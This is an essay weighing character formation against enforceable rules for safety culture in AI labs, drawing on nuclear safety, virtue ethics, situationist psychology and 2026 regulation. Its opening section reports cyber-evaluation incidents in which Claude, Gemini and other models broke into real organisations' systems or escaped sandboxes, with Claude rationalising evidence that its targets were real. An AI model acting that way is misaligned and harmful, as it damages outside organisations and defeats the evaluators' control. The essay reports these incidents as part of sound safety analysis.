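# Can safety culture in AI labs be built by forming people rather than by writing rules?

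## What safety culture, formation and rules mean in an AI lab

Safety culture is the set of shared habits, beliefs and expectations that shape how an organisation treats danger when nobody is checking. The term came from the nuclear industry in the 1980s and later spread to aviation, medicine and the oil business. It is now common in debates about the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, where people disagree about how such a culture comes about. Some trust in employees' character, their training and the standards their profession has taught them to hold themselves to. Others trust written requirements, inspections and penalties. A third group looks to the design of the organisation, meaning who reports to whom, who can stop a release and who gains from an early one.

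### The open connection

Before they release a model, AI companies test whether it can carry out cyberattacks. A tester builds the network of a made-up company, tells the model to break in, and watches how far it gets. The mock network should normally have no connection to the internet. On July 30, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that on three occasions the network had been connected, and that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three outside organisations. Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that built the tests, had misunderstood each other about the set-up. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, and neither company knew otherwise until Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in late July. Anthropic was able to contact two of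 the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. In September Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed.

Other labs had the same problem with the same contractor. OpenAI and Meta each said their models had reached the public internet during Irregular's tests, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. On September 18 Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three real companies' systems during a test in May, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). In a separate OpenAI case from July, models broke out of a sealed environment through a flaw nobody knew about, so checking for an open connection would not have prevented it.

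Anthropic at first described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. By September it had changed its mind, concluding that the models had explained away evidence that their targets were real and had recklessly carried on. But it also held that none of this would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. That leaves the question of what would have made the people involved check the connection.

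Validating every internet path before testing is an ordinary check, and Anthropic's July account lists it among the measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* suggests why people might skip it, because a round of testing involves thousands of simulations, usually with a turnaround of 48 to 72 hours. Irregular's staff customarily looked up each made-up company name to make sure that no real company used it, but in one test they did this and missed a little-known real domain. Whatever custom they had for checking the internet connection also failed.

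One possible answer is a habit of care. An engineer who has spent years around dangerous software checks where the network leads before starting an attack on it, and would feel uneasy not checking. *Formation* is the slow shaping of a person's character, judgement and professional identity through practice, example and membership of a community. Its main appeal is that it might lead someone to check even when nobody has thought to require it. Its limit is that careful people check what they have some reason to doubt, and each company believed that the environment was sealed.

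Another answer is a colleague who expects the check. *Institutional norms* are unwritten workplace expectations that people enforce on each other through approval, disapproval and status. If a colleague always asks "did you test the sandbox?", saying no soon becomes embarrassing. In this case the work involved two companies, and a norm at one would have had little influence on staff at the other.

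The remaining answer is a *compliance regime*, a set of written requirements backed by monitoring and penalties, whether a company or a legislature sets them. Under such a regime, a named person certifies before every run that the connection is closed, someone else audits the certificates, and anyone who skips the step is penalised. Anthropic moved in this direction after the incidents. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, the company admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It asked every outside organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a list of practices, including verifying the configuration before each evaluation. The post doesn't specify a penalty for partners that skip this check, though losing the work is an obvious possibility.

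Irregular promised a clearer process for documenting each set-up and agreeing it with customers. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, complained to The Record that the company had given no dates, named no one responsible for the corrective measures and set no criteria by which an outsider could verify them. Deadlines, named responsibility and verifiable criteria are roughly what distinguish a compliance regime from a good intention.

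Rules depend on the judgement of the people who carry them out, however, as a small example in the August post illustrates. Anthropic runs automated monitors over the practice tasks it uses to train its models, and a human has to rule on each task the monitors flag. Anthropic found that in some cases reviewers had done the required review but dismissed sound warnings as false alarms, and flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have.

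### Safety culture after Chernobyl

Nuclear engineers met the same difficulty forty years earlier. An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) used the words "safety culture" in its report on the April 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl power plant. The phrase came into wide use before people agreed on what it meant. The group's *Safety Culture* (IAEA, 1991) defined it as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that nuclear safety issues receive, as an overriding priority, the attention their significance warrants.

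The group stressed that safety culture is a matter of structure as well as attitude. It described two components, a framework that managers are responsible for and the response of staff who work within it, and said that the national basis for both lay in legislation. It considered sound procedures necessary but not adequate if people went through them mechanically. Because it expected everyone in the industry to say they did all this already, it added a long list of questions that organisations could use to examine themselves, reasoning that attitudes are intangible but can be seen in their effects.

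In 1986 the IAEA group relied on the account of the accident that Soviet authorities presented in Vienna, which blamed the operators almost entirely. By 1992 the group had new information and put much more weight on the reactor's design and a weak regulator. Some of the operators' supposed violations turned out not to have broken any rule. The group still thought critical actions were "most ill judged", and it condemned the staff for changing the test procedure on the spot without approval. It also found that Soviet regulations had already contained many requirements of a safety culture, but nobody had enforced them.

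A Soviet commission, whose report the IAEA group printed as an annex, cited psychological studies that found the Chernobyl staff "no better, but no worse" than the staff of other nuclear plants. This rules out the idea that the accident happened because one plant had unusually bad people. It doesn't show that the character of the staff didn't matter, because the same system had trained the workers at the other plants. If that system had formed all of them badly, the studies would still have found no difference.

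*Safety climate* is a narrower term than safety culture, though the two are often used interchangeably. It refers to what staff say in surveys about how much their organisation values safety. The Israeli psychologist Dov Zohar introduced the measure in 1980, in a study of factory workers, and researchers like it because a questionnaire is cheap and yields a number. Climate is a sign of culture, but it can mislead because people cannot report habits they do not notice. Caroline Pike, who advises on safety culture at the IAEA, said in World Nuclear News' *IAEA launches tool for enhancing safety culture* that culture "often affects our behaviour unconsciously". In the spring of 2026, staff at a testing company might have answered honestly that their employer took safety very seriously, and the connection would still have been open.

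### Where "formation" comes from

The word "formation" comes from religious training. Catholic seminaries use it for the training of priests, which a 1992 document by Pope John Paul II divided into human, spiritual, intellectual and pastoral parts. Studying theology is therefore only one part of becoming a priest. The rest comes from living for years under a common discipline and learning from the example of older priests.

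Medical educators borrowed the idea, and *Educating Physicians*, a 2010 book on the training of doctors, made it a main theme. The book came from the Carnegie Foundation for the Advancement of Teaching, an American research centre that had already studied the education of clergy. In medicine, *professional identity formation* is the process by which a trainee comes to think, act and feel like a member of the profession. The US National Science Foundation uses a similar phrase, the "professional formation of engineers", for the formal and informal processes and the values through which people become engineers.

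AI research has no licence to practise and nothing quite like a seminary or a hospital residency. People enter it from doctoral programmes, start-ups and other branches of software. Almost all the evidence on formation therefore comes from other fields rather than from trials inside AI labs.

Formation works through several channels, which are easy to confuse because a good training programme uses all of them. One is *character*, meaning lasting dispositions such as honesty, patience and courage. Character includes *practical wisdom*, the ability to see what a particular situation calls for when no rule settles it. An engineer with practical wisdom might wonder whether a made-up company name belongs to somebody, and wonder again six months later because somebody may have registered it as a domain since. Character changes slowly, and much of it is formed before a lab hires someone.

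*Ethics education* is the formal part of formation and consists of courses, case discussions and professional codes. A lab could introduce it within weeks and assess what people had learned. The assessment would not show whether they behave differently, because a person can reason very well about a case in a classroom and still start a test on Friday evening without checking first.

In *socialisation into norms*, newcomers learn what is normal by watching the people around them. Medical educators use the term *hidden curriculum* for what trainees learn from their seniors' behaviour rather than from formal teaching. If a senior engineer skips the connection check because results are due in the morning, the junior engineer learns that the check is optional, regardless of what the induction course taught.

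Socialisation overlaps with institutional norms, but a norm belongs to the workplace, while formation changes the person in a way that lasts. Suppose the engineer who always checks moves to a company where nobody does. Formation explains the habit if it continues there, but if the engineer stops checking after a month, the habit depended on the old colleagues.

### Choices that outsiders cannot see

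A *frontier lab* is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta, that develops the most capable AI models. Most have published a *frontier safety framework*, a policy on which dangers the company tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a set threshold. Lawmakers in California and the European Union have given these promises some legal force. A framework can settle large decisions, like whether to release a model, but it is much less useful for small everyday ones, such as whether to take a contractor's word about a network, read a log to the end, or treat a warning as a false alarm.

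People outside the company rarely learn how staff made those choices, and might not be able to judge them if they did. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, point out that the expertise needed to evaluate frontier systems comes from building them, so it is concentrated inside the labs. Secrecy adds to the problem. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the independent evaluation group METR had unusually close access to study how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. An auditor of staff conduct could run into the same obstacle. Labs can choose to give outsiders more access. For the test incidents,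 Anthropic agreed to give METR broad access to transcripts and to let employees share confidential information.

Otherwise the public depends on insiders. *Speaking up* means raising a safety concern inside the organisation. *Whistleblowing* means reporting wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, often outside. Some insiders comment in public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported that Samuel Marks of Anthropic did so after a colleague resigned, citing models' break-ins at real companies.

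Insiders can also stop seeing a danger. *Normalisation of deviance* is the gradual process by which departing from a safety standard comes to seem normal because nothing has yet gone wrong. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea from the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers had seen seals erode on repeated flights that returned safely. Barkett and colleagues argue that AI labs, under commercial pressure and with weak outside oversight, are prone to the same drift, and that an organisation can drift even if it completes every safety process. An unchecked connection could fit this pattern. Irregular put the incidents at fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, so people could have wrongly concluded from the many uneventful runs that the connection was safe.

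Barkett and colleagues base their argument on *Challenger*, the Three Mile Island reactor accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. They chose these cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they accept that such cases cannot show how often drift ends in disaster. The companies' accounts of the 2026 incidents also don't show that anyone knew of a required check and let it lapse, and a simple misunderstanding explains the facts about as well.

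### What "rather than" could mean

Whether a lab can build a safety culture by forming people *rather than* by writing rules depends on how one reads those two words.

"Rather than" could mean *instead of*, in which case a lab with well-formed staff could do without rules such as a required sign-off. This is the boldest claim, and supporting it would require evidence that well-formed people without rules do as well as ordinary people with them. The group that defined safety culture would not have accepted this claim, because it counted law and management as part of the culture.

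Forming people rather than writing rules could mean forming them *before* writing rules. On this reading, a lab should work on people first because rules turn into box-ticking among those who don't care about their purpose. But the rules could just as well come first. An engineer who is required to verify a connection two hundred times in order to fill in a form may develop the habit and keep it after the form is gone. Evidence for this reading would have to show that the order makes a difference.

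"Rather than" could also mean *in addition to*, which is the most modest claim and the easiest to test. A lab could give two teams identical rules, form the members of only one, and check whether that team catches more open connections. If it does not, formation has not made the team safer, even if its members are admirable people.

Any such comparison has to account for a *selection effect*, a difference between groups caused by who joined or left them rather than by what the groups did to their members. A lab whose engineers always check the connection may have taught them to, or may have hired people who already did. The head of that lab might not mind which, but it matters a good deal for the industry as a whole, because hiring careful people away from a competitor doesn't change how many careful people there are.

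## The case for forming people

People who favour formation start from a limit of rules, which is that someone has to write a rule before the case it applies to comes up. Ryan Khurana, a technology policy researcher, made this point in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Virtues Not Principles* (2020). Khurana argued that no checklist can cover every risk worth looking for, because checklists grow out of harms that somebody has already documented. At its strongest, the argument for formation runs like this:

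1. A rule covers only the kinds of case that its authors foresaw.
2. Work on advanced AI constantly produces cases that nobody foresaw.
3. In those cases, safety depends on the judgement and motives of whoever is present.
4. People acquire good judgement and good motives mainly through practice and example.
5. A lab that wants to be safe therefore has to form its people.

One objection to the first step is that rules can be broad. A lab could tell staff to stop and ask whenever something looks wrong, which would cover cases nobody has imagined. But following that rule depends on the qualities that formation is supposed to produce, because an engineer has to notice that something looks wrong and be willing to stop. The second step fits some of the 2026 incidents better than others. OpenAI's models escaped a sealed environment through a flaw nobody knew about, whereas a rule could easily have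 covered an open internet connection.

Even if every step is right, the argument only supports forming people in addition to writing rules, because it gives no reason to drop the rules for cases people foresaw. Khurana criticizes rules more than the argument requires, calling penalties slow and costly to enforce and writing that "good incentives are no substitute for good citizens". But Khurana doesn't think work on principles is useless.

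### Habit and practical wisdom

The fourth step comes from Aristotle, who argued in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that people become just by doing just things, as builders learn by building and musicians by playing. But it seems that only someone who is already just could do just things. Aristotle answered that a beginner can do the right thing under someone else's direction, as a pupil can write a correct sentence with a teacher's help. The act becomes fully virtuous only when the person knows what they are doing, chooses it for its own sake and does it from a settled disposition.

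A new engineer in a lab might read test logs to the end because a senior colleague insists on it. After a few years, the engineer understands the purpose of reading them and would do it anyway. On an ordinary day this understanding would make no visible difference, but it would lead the engineer to investigate when the logs are fine and something else is odd, even if nobody has said to look at it.

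Habit alone doesn't tell people what to do in a situation they have never faced. Aristotle thought that required practical wisdom, which he distinguished from cleverness, the ability to find the means to any goal, good or bad. He observed that young people can be excellent at geometry without having practical wisdom, because it concerns particular cases, which people learn about from experience. The AI industry is young, so people working in it may not yet have enough of that experience.

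Aristotle saw law as a way of forming people. He thought that good lawmakers make citizens good by training them in good habits, and that most people need laws throughout their lives. Because laws are general, they sometimes go wrong in particular cases, and someone then has to correct them as the lawmaker would have wanted. He compared this to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to fit the stone.

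### Programming as a practice

Aristotle had citizens of a small Greek city in mind. Alasdair MacIntyre, a Scottish philosopher who died in 2025, offered a version that fits professions better. His book *After Virtue* (1981) defines a *practice* as a complex cooperative activity with its own standards of excellence. People who try to meet those standards gain goods they could not get any other way, and over time they extend their abilities and their idea of what the activity is for. Chess, farming and architecture are practices, but laying bricks on its own is not.

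MacIntyre explained these *internal goods* with the example of a child who plays chess only because an adult gives them sweets for each win. The child has every reason to cheat if cheating would work. But if the child comes to enjoy what chess itself offers, such as a particular kind of analysis and competitive intensity, cheating would defeat the purpose, because winning that way doesn't provide those things. Sweets, money and fame are *external goods*, which people can get in many other ways. MacIntyre defined virtues as the acquired qualities people need to achieve internal goods, and he thought every practice requires honesty, courage and justice.

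If this is right, an engineer who cares about the craft has a reason to do the work properly whether or not anyone audits it. Dominic Burbidge applies the idea to software in *AI Ethics Is Simpler Than You Think* (The New Atlantis, autumn 2025). He argues that an AI ethics not centred on the people who design AI will only react to events, and that programmers will find the right standards as they build. Programming is already highly cooperative, since few programmers can do much alone and many projects depend on strangers who fix each other's bugs. Burbidge still sees a place for hard ethical rules and for punishing people who use AI badly.

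Burbidge raises two doubts about whether programming is a practice. It has no long tradition, which only time can change. More seriously, it isn't yet evident that programmers are extending their understanding of what their work is for, as MacIntyre's definition requires. Burbidge proposes combining technical training with philosophy and bringing programmers closer to the people they serve, for instance by training specialists in medical or legal programming.

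The essay also rests on the claim that AI is a "simple and limited instrument", which is now hard to defend. In the 2026 incidents, Claude models explained away evidence that their targets were real, which a simple instrument would not do. The argument from practices does not need this claim and is perhaps stronger without it, because a more surprising technology leaves more to the judgement of the people near it.

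A harder problem is that the internal goods of a practice need not include safety. Breaking into a computer system takes skill, patience and imagination, and hackers share standards as demanding as those of chess players. In the same way, a researcher could love the craft of making models more capable and regard safety checks as an interruption. MacIntyre allowed that some practices might be evil. So caring about the craft makes a lab safer only if its members already count safety as part of good work, and someone has to get them to see it that way.

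Pope Leo XIV has made a similar appeal in religious terms. In his *Message of the Holy Father to participants in the “Builders AI Forum 2025”* (2025), he urged AI developers to treat moral discernment, which is close to practical wisdom, as an essential part of their job, on the grounds that every design choice expresses a vision of humanity. A year later, in an address to AI researchers, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (2026), he put more emphasis on institutions. He said that many of the ethical principles were already known, and that perhaps the most urgent need was for institutions able to put them into practice, with shared standards and independent oversight. The two appeals are compatible, but Leo, whose church has centuries of experience in forming people, evidently does not expect formation to be enough.

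### Hagendorff's six virtues

Neither Burbidge nor the Pope says in much detail what a company should do. The fullest proposal is in *AI virtues* (2020), by Thilo Hagendorff, who was then at the University of Tübingen. He complained that companies had published many lists of ethical principles, but that breaking the principles had few or no consequences and knowing them hardly changed what developers did. He went through reviews of these lists and asked, for each principle, what sort of person would tend to satisfy it without being told. Four "basic" virtues covered all the principles, and he added two "second-order" virtues, prudence and fortitude, because decent people often fail to act on their values.

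| Virtue | What it should lead a person to do | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Justice | Treat people without prejudice, and use AI only where its use is fair | Fairness, inclusion, non-discrimination |
| Honesty | Admit errors and disclose how a system works | Transparency, openness, explainability |
| Responsibility | Feel accountable even when many people share the work | Accountability, accuracy, attention to long-term consequences |
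| Care | Notice what other people need and try to keep them from harm | Safety, security, privacy, well-being |
| Prudence | Recognise one's own biases and excuses | Resisting self-deception |
| Fortitude | Speak up and hold to a judgement under pressure | Resisting peers, authority, deadlines and money |

Prudence is Hagendorff's word for practical wisdom, but he uses it more narrowly than Aristotle did, to mean mostly knowing how one's own thinking goes wrong. For example, people tend to rate themselves as more ethical than average and to blame others when things fail. They also excuse themselves by using euphemisms or assuming that the group is responsible. One of his examples is a developer who values safety but still accepts rushed work with poor quality checks. Fortitude is for resisting outside pressure, as when a manager orders the release of a risky product and an employee insists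 on piloting it first.

Hagendorff thought adults could acquire these virtues at work, and he listed ten measures to help them. Five concern individual staff, who should learn what the virtues are, learn practical ways to deal with ethical problems, and come to believe that their choices make a difference. They should also discuss their decisions and hypothetical scenarios with colleagues, and commit themselves in public, since people feel bound by what they have said in front of others.

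The other five concern the organisation. Managers should set an example, because employees copy them, and the company should build a caring ethical climate. It should reduce stress and time pressure, and welcome criticism from outside. It should also hire more women, whom Hagendorff describes, citing business ethics research, as less tolerant of unethical conduct. He did not want companies to rely on simple reward-and-punishment schemes, because staff might neglect whatever the scheme doesn't measure, or break a rule and accept the fine.

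Hagendorff did not test this programme, and some of the psychology behind it has since weakened. For example, the idea that ethical decisions use up a limited store of mental energy did poorly in large replications. Several of the measures also would not form anyone's character. Hiring more women changes who works at a company rather than their character, and a longer deadline may help careless people as much as careful ones. If a lab adopted all ten measures and had fewer accidents, it would be hard to say that virtue was the reason.

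### Petrov's decision

People often cite Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, as an example of character preventing a disaster. On the night of September 26, 1983, he was on duty at an early-warning centre near Moscow when the computer reported an American missile launch and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He was right, and investigators later attributed the false alarm to sunlight reflecting off high clouds, which the satellites had registered as missiles.

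Robin Phillips, in an essay on AI and virtue for Mere Orthodoxy, credits Petrov with patience, prudence, attentiveness and courage, and concludes that rules and procedures "will never save us". Petrov's job was to report what the system showed to more senior officers, who would have had to decide what to do. He had no missiles to launch, though Phillips describes him as refusing the computer's order to launch. He reported his own judgement in place of the computer's, which was still a grave responsibility to take with only minutes to think.

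Petrov's reasons for doubting the alarm were partly technical. He had been trained to expect far more than five missiles in a real American attack, he didn't fully trust the new warning system, and ground radar showed nothing. He also told the BBC in 2013 that he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and that his colleagues were professional soldiers who had learned to give and obey orders. This looks like evidence for formation, since his civilian education had made him a different kind of officer. Training and character are hard to separate in his case, because he needed both the knowledge to doubt the alarm and the nerve to say so.

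Luck also played a part. Petrov said he had never been certain the alarm was false. If the missiles had been real, the same patience and independence would have delayed the warning, and nobody would now use him as an example. Three years later, the Chernobyl operators also departed from an agreed procedure on their own judgement, and the IAEA's advisory group condemned them for it. We can't tell whether officers like Petrov make a warning system safer without knowing how often they overrule it rightly and wrongly, and no such record exists. His case shows that a person's judgement can catch an error that a machine and its procedures have missed, but not how far to rely on such people.

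### Seminary students in a hurry

Some psychologists and philosophers doubt that character explains much behaviour. Their view, *situationism*, is that small features of a situation often predict people's behaviour better than their supposed traits do. Its best-known evidence comes from a seminary, the kind of institution where the term "formation" originated.

In 1973 the psychologists John Darley and Daniel Batson published an experiment with 40 students at Princeton Theological Seminary. Each student prepared a short talk in one building and then walked to another to record it. Some were to speak on the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller helps a wounded stranger after two religious men have passed him by. The others were to speak on jobs for seminary graduates. Before they set off, the experimenter told some students that they were late, others that the assistant was ready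 for them, and the rest that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning.

Some kind of help was offered by 63% of the students with time to spare, 45% of those who were on time, and 10% of those who were late. Among students about to speak on the Good Samaritan, 53% helped, compared with 29% of the others, but Darley and Batson did not find this difference statistically significant. The students' answers to questionnaires about their religious outlook did not predict who would stop.

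In *Lack of Character* (2002), the philosopher John Doris used studies like this to argue that most people probably don't have traits such as compassion, as Aristotle's followers understand them. If they did, they would act compassionately across a wide range of situations, including mildly inconvenient ones, but in experiments, trivial changes to the situation alter people's behaviour a great deal. Doris thought people instead have *local* traits, such as being honest in exams or brave at sea, which may not carry over to anything else. He advised people to trust their character less and try harder to stay out of situations that bring out the worst in them.

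For an AI lab, this would mean that staff who are very careful in an unhurried review could still be careless before a deadline. Irregular's staff had short turnaround times and may often have been rushed, like the late students.

The experiment is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Only eight students had time to spare and only ten were late. Five of the eight helped, compared with one of the ten. In 1975 the psychologist Anthony Greenwald reanalysed the data with Bayesian methods, which compare how well the results fit each hypothesis. He concluded that the data favoured the view that preparing to talk about the Good Samaritan did make people more helpful, and that the study was too small to rule this out. Batson and other colleagues found in a 1978 follow-up that hurry reduced helping mainly when students believed the experimenter was counting on them.

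That second result supports one of the replies from virtue ethicists. Rachana Kamtekar and others argue that a virtue shows in how a person weighs reasons, so a single action is poor evidence about it. A late student who walked on might have been torn between helping a stranger in trouble and keeping a promise to someone who was waiting. Darley and Batson themselves suspected that conflict explained the students' behavior better than callousness did. This explanation reflects better on the students, but it offers a lab little reassurance. An engineer who skips a check to avoid letting a customer down has also weighed two obligations and chosen the wrong one.

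Another reply is that real virtue is rare, as Aristotle thought, so it is no surprise that most people fail. Doris answered that an ideal hardly anyone reaches has little practical use. He seems to have the stronger argument, at least for organisations. A lab with thousands of staff needs ordinary people to behave reliably, because a handful of exceptional ones will not be present at every test.

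The most useful reply treats virtue as a skill. Julia Annas, in *Intelligent Virtue* (2011), compares becoming virtuous to learning a craft, which takes practice, feedback and a wish to improve. People perform skills badly in conditions they have never practised in. If care works the same way, a lab should train people to be careful when they are late and tired, as airlines train pilots for engine failures. The Princeton experiment does not show whether such training works. Its students were partway through their formation, but Darley and Batson did not compare them with people outside the seminary or test them before they entered it. Ordinary students in the same hurry might have done worse, or just as well. Evidence on whether the training works has to come from elsewhere, including trials of ethics teaching.

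### Formation into shared error

So far the worry has been that formation might not work. It could also work very well and teach everybody the same mistake.

The community worried about catastrophic risks from AI has formed many of its own members. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) examines four of its activities: online forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions. The paper opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads books like *Superintelligence* and follows the forums. The student then chooses a career to reduce AI risk, joins a technology company, and reads safety papers on the same forums after work. This is a fair description of formation, with a shared literature, admired figures and a sense of vocation.

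Ahmed and colleagues argue that the community's ways of recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. Newcomers learn what to worry about from the same people who will later judge their research. If those people have overlooked something, newcomers will probably overlook it too, and the agreement will look like confirmation. The study doesn't show that the community is wrong about AI, since a group that had formed its members around true beliefs could look much the same from outside.

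Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that researchers, funders and lab employees in the field often live near one another, work in the same buildings, and are friends or partners. Transformer discloses that its own main funder also pays for much of the field's research. According to the article, this closeness helps people share information quickly and saves them time vetting strangers. But a small circle can easily mistake groupthink for truth. The article cites researchers who fear that studies of "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues its own goals, may repeat the mistakes of scientists in the 1970s who convinced themselves that apes had learned language.

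Defenders of formation can reply that rules don't protect against a shared mistake, since the people who write the rules may share it. They can add that a good formation teaches people to look for their own errors. MacIntyre described a living tradition as an argument that continues over generations, partly about what the tradition is for, and he thought a tradition was dying or dead if its members had stopped arguing. Members of the AI safety community do criticise it. When the interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked people in the field what mistakes it had made, their answers included insularity and too little independent thought.

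Self-criticism only catches errors that members can see. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) takes up the worry about a closed community and proposes that researchers document their safety claims so that outsiders can check them. In a pilot study, Navaie read ten papers on making AI systems behave as intended. Nine discussed their limitations in some substance, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external team's attempt to break its central claim. The study was small and had only one reader, and discussing limitations is an easy standard to meet. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if researchers had learned to be candid about their doubts but had no outsiders to test the claims they didn't doubt. A lab can encourage its staff to welcome such tests, but outsiders still have to carry them out, and they need enough access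 to do so properly.

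## The case for rules and outside enforcement

People who favour rules think safety should not depend on whether a company is willing to be checked. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute called it unacceptable that people affected by AI must rely on developers' personal convictions, companies' fear of bad publicity, or public outcry. He did not deny that some developers have strong convictions, and he took some hope from protests by Google employees. But he thought people often sacrifice a great deal to act on such convictions.

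### What doctors have and AI developers lack

By 2019 at least 84 initiatives had published principles for ethical AI, and a review had found that many of them resembled the four classic principles of medical ethics. Mittelstadt argued that this resemblance was misleading, because principles work in medicine thanks to four supporting conditions that AI development lacks.

Doctors have a common aim, the patient's health, and *fiduciary duties*, which are legal duties to put a client's interests first. AI developers have no equivalent of a patient, and their employers answer to shareholders. Mittelstadt concluded that putting principles into practice becomes "a competitive, not cooperative, process", in which each party pushes for its own interests. This is still true in late 2026. Lawmakers have given labs some duties to the public, but a duty to publish a safety plan is much narrower than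 a fiduciary duty.

Medicine also has a long professional history. The American Medical Association wrote its first code of ethics in 1847, and the profession has revised its standards since, often after terrible abuses. AI developers, by contrast, come from many disciplines, and the codes of the main computing associations are short and theoretical. Labs have narrowed this difference slightly by sharing some safety practices, but most of these date from 2023 or later.

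The next gap is in methods. Hospitals turn principles into daily practice through ethics committees, accreditation and precedents from earlier cases. In 2019, researchers had tried the equivalent methods for AI mostly in universities. Labs have since developed methods for the most extreme dangers, such as testing whether a model could help build a biological weapon. Nobody has proved that these methods are sufficient, and they do little for fairness or dignity, two of Mittelstadt's main examples.

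A negligent doctor can be sued or lose the licence to practise. If a computing association expels a member, that person can go on working as before. The law has changed most in this area, because California can now fine a large AI company for breaking its own safety policy. But the company pays the fine, and an engineer who carelessly approves a dangerous test still has no licence that could be revoked. Mittelstadt suggested licensing the developers of high-risk systems, though he noted that earlier proposals to license computing professionals had made little progress.

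Accountability is also the easiest of the four for a legislature to supply, because a legislature can create a penalty in one session but has no way to produce a century of professional history.

### Why careful labs race

Competition is a separate reason for rules, and it applies even if everyone in the industry has good character. Suppose two labs each choose whether to finish their safety tests before releasing a model or rush it out. The numbers below are invented, and higher is better. Lab A's result comes first in each pair.

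| | Lab B waits | Lab B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A waits** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Lab A rushes** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by rushing whether B waits (4 rather than 3) or rushes (2 rather than 1). B faces the same choice, so both rush and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A defender of formation could object that good people would not enjoy a lead won by skipping tests. If this lowers the payoff for rushing while the other lab waits from 4 to 2, each lab now prefers to wait if the other does too. But a lab that expects its rival to rush still gets 1 by waiting and 2 by rushing. Its staff may even feel obliged to rush because they believe the world is safer with a careful lab in front. Good character has turned the dilemma into a problem of trust, in which each lab has to judge the character of people at the other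 lab without being able to observe them.

An enforceable rule changes the payoffs for both labs. If a regulator catches a rushing lab with probability *q* and imposes a penalty *F*, the average penalty for rushing is *qF*. In the original table, waiting is then the better choice whatever the rival does if *qF* is greater than 1. A regulator that catches half of all violations therefore needs a penalty greater than 2.

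Real labs are not playing a single round of a two-player game, and an accident would hurt a lab that rushed. The rule also has to bind every serious rival, including foreign ones. Still, labs have written the game's reasoning into their own policies. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found "marginal risk" clauses in the policies of both OpenAI and Anthropic. Under Anthropic's clause, the company might lower its safeguards if another developer had built a dangerous capability without equivalent ones, on the grounds that it would be adding little to the danger.

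### The rules in late 2026

The oldest rules are voluntary frontier safety frameworks, which METR proposed in 2023 and the first company tried out that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks, and four more joined later. Twelve had done so by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

A typical framework works like this:

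1. The company names a dangerous ability, such as helping someone with basic training to make a biological weapon.
2. It sets a threshold, and tests its models before release and sometimes during training.
3. If a model reaches the threshold, the company must protect it better against theft and restrict what users can do with it.
4. If the company can't put those safeguards in place, it stops releasing the model or stops developing it.

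Halting development is the last step and the most costly, and not every lab has promised to do it. METR found conditions for halting in eight of the twelve frameworks.

California's SB 53 made these promises enforceable. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), METR's guide for lab staff, the law covers developers who have used at least 10^26 computing operations to train a model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework, follow it, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. All covered developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects some whistleblowers.

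These categories are fairly narrow. They cover catastrophes, loss of control that causes death or injury, and models that deceptively subvert their developer's controls. The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July would not obviously qualify, because they injured nobody and the company did not attribute them to deception.

The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. OpenAI's revenue in the three months to June 2026 was $6.7 billion, according to 刘 (2026), *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. That is about $1 million every twenty minutes. The fine (*F* in the table) is far too small to keep a lab from rushing unless violations multiply or the law works in some other way, such as by embarrassing the company or giving its safety staff a legal argument to use with their managers.

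New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, is similar to SB 53 but requires more detailed frameworks and allows only 72 hours to report an incident.

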